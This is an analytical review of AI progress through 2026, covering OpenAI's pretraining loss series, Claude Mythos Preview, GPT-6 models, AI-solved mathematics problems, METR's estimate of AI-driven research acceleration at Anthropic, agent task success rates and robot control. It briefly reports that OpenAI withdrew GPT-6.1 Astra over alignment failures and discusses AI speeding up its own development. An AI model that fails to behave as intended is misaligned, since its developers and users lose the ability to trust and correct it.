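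According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the fall began with GPT-5.3 and continued through GPT-6.2, with a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. The one exception to the flat stretch before it was GPT-4.5, the large model that disappointed people in early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did fourteen months later. OpenAI therefore already had a better pretrained model in 2025 but built its products on weaker ones, to which it could apply more reinforcement learning. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5 also helps test Pachocki's thesis. OpenAI did not class GPT-4.5 as a frontier model, while Greg Brockman called GPT-5.5 a new class of intelligence. If the two were about equally good at prediction, most of the difference between them came from post-training.

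Pachocki attributes the steep fall of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. This fits Epoch AI's September 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. However, Pachocki does not say how much compute any of the models used, so we can't tell from the series how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

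### What the score on held-out code measures

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code is a sensible choice because copies of it are unlikely to appear in web data. Pachocki chose this measure because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

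A model can also get better at code without improving as much at other things. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code so that researchers would not have to assume that a low loss on one kind carries over to the rest. The series is therefore good evidence about programming, weaker evidence about prose, and no direct evidence about images or physical tasks.

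Even on the right kind of text, a model can have low perplexity and still get the answer wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for the type of neural network behind language models. If such a network predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite very low perplexity. This is largely because perplexity averages over all the tokens, so one bad prediction has little effect on it in a long sequence. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and a model gives 99% to each correct token except the decisive one, which gets 1%. The log-perplexity is only 0.015, although the model would almost certainly get the decisive token wrong.

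Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small. A small sample makes the result depend on the quirks of that text, though it adds little random error to comparisons between models, since all are tested on the same text. If the snapshot is recent, for example, it could exaggerate the fall in two ways. It may use software libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4, and it may contain code that earlier OpenAI models wrote, which could be unusually easy for later ones to predict.

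A change of tokenizer could have had the opposite effect. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz worries that the chart may not correct for it. Suppose the old tokenizer split some code into 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4 averaged a loss of 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 950 tokens, an equally good model would average 0.96 and look worse. The models might therefore have improved slightly from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, where the chart is flat. The switch would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

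Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of the measure: scores are hard to compare between companies, log-perplexity does not correspond to any task people need done, it misses advances outside pretraining, and its lowest possible value is unknown. The omission of post-training is the most serious weakness for dating leaps, because the advance made by o1, the strongest candidate for the leap of 2024, does not show up in the series.

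Microsoft has shown that companies can manage the first weakness by cooperating. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the pretrained model MAI-2 Base. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use its test text, and the two companies use the same tokenizer, so their figures are directly comparable. Suleyman placed MAI-2 Base in the same range as the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenizers, he suggested bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens. This solves the tokenizer problem, but companies would still need to use the same text.

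In October, Suleyman told staff that Microsoft's pretrained model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*. The November statement made a more modest comparison. If the compute claim is roughly right, a rival can reach OpenAI's recent level of pretraining with much less compute, and a gain at one company may spread to others within months.

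### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it withheld a general release and began a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Many people saw the model as an obvious leap, and that view can be tested fairly carefully using the model's scores.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores cannot be compared with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's models had been gaining almost 16 points a year on that version. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. The two models came out 61 days apart, and the earlier pace would have added 2.6 points in that time. Mythos Preview was therefore roughly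 five points above the earlier trend, or about four months ahead of it.

It is much harder to say whether the trend itself became steeper. If the trend line changes slope at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's pace rises to 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the old pace. If it changes at Opus 4.6, the pace rises to 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times the old one. The second figure is the source of the "over eight months" in the article's title, but it depends almost entirely on one model, which is too little evidence to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump.

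Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it was on the earlier trend, which suggests that Mythos Preview was a single jump. The obvious explanation for the jump is size, since leaks described Mythos Preview as the first of a new class of models larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated from Anthropic's total supply of compute that training it took about 10^27 operations, but this could easily be too high. Anthropic keeps the details secret and says only that it can attribute the gains it has identified to human research.

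Forecasts of the model's time horizon also differed before METR measured it. On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted 16 hours from the relation between earlier models' benchmark scores and their horizons. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* used a single coding benchmark and got 5.7 times the horizon of Opus 4.6, or about 68 hours. Forecasting AI Futures converted the steepest ECI trend into doublings and got 87 hours.

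METR tested an early version and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This agrees with Donahue's figure but hardly confirms it, because METR's suite has only five tasks that take a person 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, the suite can show that a model is better than modest, but not whether it is very good or extraordinary. METR stopped highlighting exact estimates above 16 hours.

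The 80% horizon is more informative because it falls where METR has plenty of tasks. It rose from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 1.4 doublings. People in the LessWrong discussion attributed to METR a rate of one doubling every 4.3 months, which would make this rise about six months of progress. Eight ECI points at Anthropic's earlier pace also amount to about six months. The agreement is encouraging, but Lewis's warning that the two measures may share the same distortions also applies here. METR also cautions that most reasonable changes to its statistical model lower the recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones.

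It is less clear whether the model could do a new kind of task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Benchmarks may not capture what made Anthropic so cautious. But if the two models were equally capable, Mythos Preview was more part of an improvement that OpenAI shared than a leap by Anthropic alone.

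Mythos Preview probably counts as a capability leap by the first criterion, but a small one. It was about four months early, whereas o1 was about nine months ahead of the trend for non-reasoning models when it appeared. Later comparisons will need a different measure. A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, thinks METR may soon be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

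### GPT-6 as a generation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but the pretraining series shows no break to match the new version number. If Suleyman's comparison is right, the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol was already near 0.82, so about 60% of the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 had happened under the GPT-5 name.

GPT-6 Astra was still clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at most tasks, including screen use and computer-aided design. Small differences in the launch figures are less reliable, because OpenAI changed several of the figures within about a day of publishing them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*). Some of the new figures were higher for Astra and lower for Anthropic's models.

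The updates that followed were uneven. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, OpenAI withdrew the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning it did not reliably behave as intended. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol instead. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. As with GPT-4.5, a better pretrained model did not automatically make a better product, though this time the model's intelligence was not in doubt.

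### The mathematical results

OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking solutions began to appear once the company upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He describes seeing the model resolve one long-standing question after another in a single Slack thread.

The best-known result came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November, mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. The same month, another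 AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, finds that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematicians' papers were resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. Searching for counterexamples accounted for only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

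Solving open problems is the strongest evidence of a capability leap in 2026, because it does not depend on the units of any index. Nobody had solved these problems before, and earlier models had tried some of them without comparable success, so Lewis's objection has little force here.

What caused the leap is less certain than the leap itself. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of events but points out that log-perplexity and mathematical ability could have improved together without one causing the other. A new pretrained model usually comes with new post-training. The amount of computation spent on a problem had also grown enormously. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The same pretrained model answering once would probably have achieved much less. A threshold at 0.76 is consistent with all this, but one company's experience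 with one sequence of models can't establish it.

### How many leaps there were

In April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow", The Decoder reported. This fits the measure he prefers, on which most of OpenAI's models had barely improved in almost three years, though it was an odd description of a period when the best models were gaining about 14 ECI points a year. He also promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". He could see what his company was training and had a product to promote, but the promise held up when the Navier–Stokes proof came less than five months later.

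Simon Willison counted differently in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, published in November. He defines an inflection point as the crossing of a useful threshold. The first came in November 2025, when coding agents became good enough for regular work. No single release was responsible. The supposedly best model changed five times that month among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*. He named April 2026 as another inflection point because spending on AI had begun to have a material effect on large companies' budgets. A count that includes such moments measures when people felt the effects of AI, which may be months after the models gained the ability.

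Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, saw no separate leaps in one important measure, the time horizon. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* describes its gains as "startlingly regular", with eight doublings between GPT-4's release and the point where METR's tasks ran out, enough to take a model from four minutes to 17 hours. A smooth curve is compatible with Willison's list, since a steep one would be expected to cross three thresholds in a year.

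Pachocki's series is harder to reconcile with the smooth curves. It shows OpenAI's pretraining going from almost flat to a steep fall in early 2026, yet the record-setting reasoning models stayed close to one straight line on the ECI until June. Perhaps post-training was yielding less by then, and better pretraining kept the pace steady instead of raising it. Or the index may respond too weakly to the abilities that pretraining improves. The ability to settle a question mathematicians had left open for decades would have added little to a model's score on any of the index's benchmarks before 2026.

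## 2026: how much AI speeds up its own development, and whether benchmarks overstate progress

Pachocki says AI played a meaningful part in designing OpenAI's latest models. If such help makes research faster, the next leap could take less than the previous two to three years, and later leaps could come faster still. For most of 2026, outsiders had little evidence of the size of this effect beyond the companies' own statements. In November, METR published an estimate for Anthropic based on access to its internal data. The same month, OpenAI released new figures on how often its agents finish real research tasks, which look much less impressive than benchmark scores.

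### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, and training compute for many kinds of work. They also saw code output, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. They held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data they had asked for. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

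The public can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

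METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### The benchmark evidence for a doubling

The published part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly 30 points a year instead of almost 16.

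Much of the evidence comes from models that the public cannot use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after it, could also explain the data from the released models alone. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible. They are also the reason METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

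The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up, since a company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders even if the leaders don't speed up.

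OpenAI's own version of the ECI also suggests a smaller change. By that measure, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the whole field since late 2024, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is only roughly 1.17 times as fast, and the comparison is inexact because the two indices use different data. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents very heavily, so if AI assistance could double the pace at any company, one would expect a larger effect there.

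Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's, even though the company was about to sell shares to the public, which could have given it a reason to exaggerate. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

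An acceleration at Anthropic therefore seems likely, but the evidence for a doubling across the industry is much weaker.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may well have kept growing, but it did not grow faster than before.

A December statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, fits this conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Kaplan attributes recent progress mainly to better algorithms and says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This casts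 further doubt on Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 for Mythos Preview, though that model could be one of the exceptions. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers also need it to test ideas.

If training compute did not cause the acceleration, other possible causes include more staff, more experiments and help from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

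According to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think Anthropic's inputs, such as spending, grew faster and that this probably explains much of the acceleration, though they do not settle what share AI contributed. The two findings may be compatible, since an AI company's spending includes the computing power that runs its agents.

Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest a far larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and making individuals 12 times as productive does not make the whole company 12 times as fast. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised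 the sample size and the wording, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

The amount of code is easier to measure but hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated what the rise would mean if each line were worth as much as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives

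8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

so a researcher would get nearly three times as much done. If AI mostly speeds up less important code, the range falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. These figures apply to researchers, who may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, so the company as a whole could speed up by less.

In September, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research work. If this work used to take 26% of the time and Claude now did it instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Most of a doubling in speed would then have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead. Staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

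### What a speed-up does to the gap between leaps

The argument for ever faster leaps is that better AI speeds up the research that produces even better AI. The size of this effect depends on how much of that research AI can speed up and whether each leap is harder than the last.

Suppose a leap takes 24 months of work at the original speed, and each leap doubles the speed at which AI lets researchers work. The table gives the months until the next leap under three assumptions.

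| Speed of research | AI speeds up all the work | AI speeds up only half the work | AI speeds up all the work, but each leap needs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 times | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 times | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| 8 times | 3 | 13.5 | 24 |

In the first case, the gaps never add up to more than 48 months however many leaps there are, so there would be infinitely many leaps within four years. The pattern must break eventually, but it could hold for several leaps first.

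In the second case, 12 months of each cycle go to things that AI cannot speed up, perhaps building data centres or waiting for a long training run. The gap between leaps is 12 + 12/*s* months, where *s* is the speedup on the other half of the work. Even if that half became instant, leaps would still be a year apart. In the third case, the research gets harder as quickly as the researchers get faster, so the gap stays the same.

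The second case also shows how staff could be 12 times faster at some work while the company is only about twice as fast. An overall speed-up of 1.9 would mean that this work took about 52% of the time before AI. Even if AI cut that time to zero, the overall speed-up would be only 2.1. Anthropic would already be close to that ceiling and could go much faster only if AI began to speed up the other 48%. The polls are too weak to support a forecast, but the calculation shows why a very large gain in coding speed need not lead to explosive progress.

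OpenAI expects limits of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company thinks hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time. Compute could also become a tighter limit once other obstacles shrink. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI therefore expected overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

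METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the report that would help most in choosing between the three cases.

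If Anthropic's current pace held steady, progress that used to take two to three years would take 13 to 19 months. At the 1.4-fold speed-up that METR found across all developers, it would take 17 to 26 months.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish real research tasks

Benchmarks consist of carefully chosen and specified tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update to its September report, instead covers work that researchers gave to coding agents as part of their jobs. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

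Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions. They succeeded at only 35% of attempts to launch training runs, 29% of tasks building environments for training and testing models, and 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate (Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026)).

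Researchers value the agents. By October the median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from $1,500 in September. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team, or 30% of its compute, for three months to keep the best coding agents. These figures measure demand and do not prove that research is advancing faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

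The main ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they identified in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named.

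### Naam's case against the charts

In the same essay, published in November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argues that internal data of this kind contradicts the best-known charts of AI progress. He looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for failures that may have been due to ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks or faulty tools.

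Naam compares these figures with a common rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The rule predicts horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, overestimated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly between June and October than either method predicts.

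The comparison exaggerates the difference in ability because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and in its earlier test such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know the project. Naam accepts that this could account for up to a tenfold difference, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

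Some of the remainder may come from the rule of thumb. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives a predicted horizon of almost nine hours, but METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview in the spring. OpenAI's October models were newer and probably better, so their true benchmark figure could be anywhere between the two, or even higher.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's claim about slow growth therefore matters more than the size of the gap.

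One can roughly check that claim by drawing METR's curve through the two success rates OpenAI published for each month. This treats the tasks in the two ranges as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the ranges' geometric midpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

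The second row supports Naam, but the first is close to the rapid growth on METR's charts. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. In real work, many failures, such as those caused by vague requests, may have little to do with task length. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder short tasks as their trust in the agents grew.

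The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it comes from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16. Naam had more detailed data, but the slow growth he found covers only about four months.

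An agent also doesn't need to succeed 80% of the time to speed up research. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends ten minutes checking the result and does the task personally if the agent failed. At a 46% success rate, the researcher spends an average of 107 minutes instead of 180, so the work goes 1.7 times as fast. If checking takes an hour, the average is 157 minutes and the work goes only 1.1 times as fast. Quick checking can therefore matter as much as reliability, and it is probably one reason agents have helped most with code.

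Naam's figures and METR's estimate for Anthropic can both be right, because Naam measures what agents finish alone, while METR estimates how fast a company improves when people direct and correct the agents. Naam's figures are strong evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme by itself, but much weaker evidence against a doubling of the pace of improvement.

### Tasks that a computer cannot check

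METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. METR is even less certain how the acceleration carries over to broader tasks with less precise goals, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of its summary. METR also says the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check may have led it to overestimate the speed-up.

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published tests that address this weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update with its main finding, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. They added tasks much longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially,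 but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI research includes designing good tests and deciding which ideas deserve an experiment. If models stay weak at these tasks, they could become the bottleneck that limits how much AI can speed up its own development. OpenAI's staff still think they have better judgment than the models about which ideas to pursue, but one pretraining researcher had no confidence that this would last long.

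## Late 2026: general-purpose models control robots and take part in laboratory work

In the summer of 2026, general-purpose models could plan a robot's actions but were poor at controlling its movements. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) tested several models on steering a simulated arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time. MolmoAct, a specialised vision-language-action model, scored 86% on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later, and it soon ranked above 40 specialised robot models on a public leaderboard.

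### How GPT-6 Astra controls an arm

The leaderboard belongs to RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated table-top tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, connected Astra to a pair of simulated arms without training it for the job. Each turn had four steps:

1. Astra received three camera pictures, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with text giving the position, angle and opening of each gripper. It got no depth measurements, so it had to judge distances from the pictures.
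2. It reasoned about the scene, then wrote a command with a target for one or both grippers in metres and degrees, and a short note explaining the move.
3. Ordinary software, with no learned component, checked the target and worked out the joint movements. If the arm could not reach the target, Astra got an error message and tried again.
4. The arm moved. Astra then received new pictures and a report of how far the gripper had ended up from the target.

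Astra had up to 100 turns per attempt. It kept all the earlier text but only the two latest sets of pictures, so its notes served as its memory. In other tests, models write a program that moves the robot through many steps at once, as in the 2022 Code as Policies experiments.

Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, while the best specialised model averaged 19.3%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% with the same commands and software, so the set-up alone cannot explain Astra's result. Astra and the specialised models were good at very different tasks.

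| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into position | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange number tiles to form the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Stack blocks as an instruction describes | 40% | 2.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra could also correct itself. Zhang and colleagues took eight pick-up tasks that it had already solved and flipped the camera images left to right. Astra solved six. When they reversed the coordinate axes without explaining the change, it solved four, and in one of these it wrote that its sense of forwards and backwards had been wrong.

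Working through written notes may even be an advantage when a task depends on memory. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts at such tasks, or 92%. Among trained robot models on the leaderboard, the best scored 61%, or 76% with nine times as much training data.

Direct control of a robot arm is a fairly clear capability leap by the second criterion, since earlier general-purpose models almost never completed such tasks. Understanding Robots reports an even larger jump in tests by Robocurve, an independent evaluator. On one task, putting a block into a bowl, the success rate rose from 5% for Claude Fable 5 to 95% for Astra.

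The cause is less clear. According to Import AI (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had not made a concerted effort to improve its models' robotics, and that their earlier progress came from "much more general scaling". We can't assume the same of Astra, because OpenAI had a robotics team while it was developing the model.

### A humanoid, real arms and a picking station

In November, Artificial Analysis tested nine models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). The models wrote code to direct the robot through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it balanced. They had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for themselves, but the scored attempts used new room layouts and lighting.

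GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, a score that includes partial credit. It completed 61 of 100 attempts in full. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. Both scored much higher than their recent predecessors, GPT-6 Astra (46.1) and Fable 5.1 (29.1).

All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing any packages, but none of them got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. They sometimes put a box on a shelf, but always by having the robot press it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once.

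Robocurve tested GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms. The model scored 97% with one harness and 66% with another, and it cost about 63 times as much to run as a specialised robot model.

A smaller Robocurve experiment shows how much difference a harness can make. With the original controls, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools, developed with OpenAI's coding agent, that let Astra adjust the arm's speed and send several commands without waiting for a new model response before each one. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, the median time fell to 4 minutes, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164 to $13.

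The Physical AI Leaderboard (PhAIL) measures whether a robot could do paid work, recording both speed and reliability. Positronic Robotics, a company that helps developers use AI in robots, launched it in March 2026. *Is Physical AI Ready?* (Positronic Robotics, 2026) describes the first task, order picking, in which a robot moves items one at a time from one container to another.

| | Reliability | Tasks per minute | Seconds per task |
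|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.1% | 0.45 | 133 |
| Person operating the robot | 94.7% | 1.83 | 33 |

The person also had to control the robot to do the task, so its arm and gripper can't account for most of the difference. But an operator is slower than someone picking by hand, and a warehouse would have to compare the robot with a hand picker too. Early in 2026, the best model on PhAIL worked at 5% of human throughput, according to Positronic Robotics' *How Do You Know If a Robot Is Getting Better?* Astra works at about a quarter of the operator's speed, but the two figures may not have the same baseline.

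### Delay and cost

A large model takes seconds to choose a movement. In a simulated test by Nvidia, each call to Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds, while specialised models needed only milliseconds, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robotics company Galbot, reports longer delays when Astra controlled a walking robot. Thirty seconds of movement required 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three quarter hours in total, and the simulation had to pause until each command arrived.

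A robot arm fixed to a table can usually stay still until its next command arrives, but a legged robot that is losing its balance may fall before then. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands per second. The models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they would have to be more than 200 times as fast.

Working in text accounts for only part of this delay, since the figure from Berman and colleagues is for models that did not write out reasoning first. Model size probably matters more. Understanding Robots reports that π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters, takes 73 milliseconds to produce a full second of movement, and that a model like Astra is estimated to have trillions. But π0 also avoids writing its movements as tokens, so size may not explain the whole difference.

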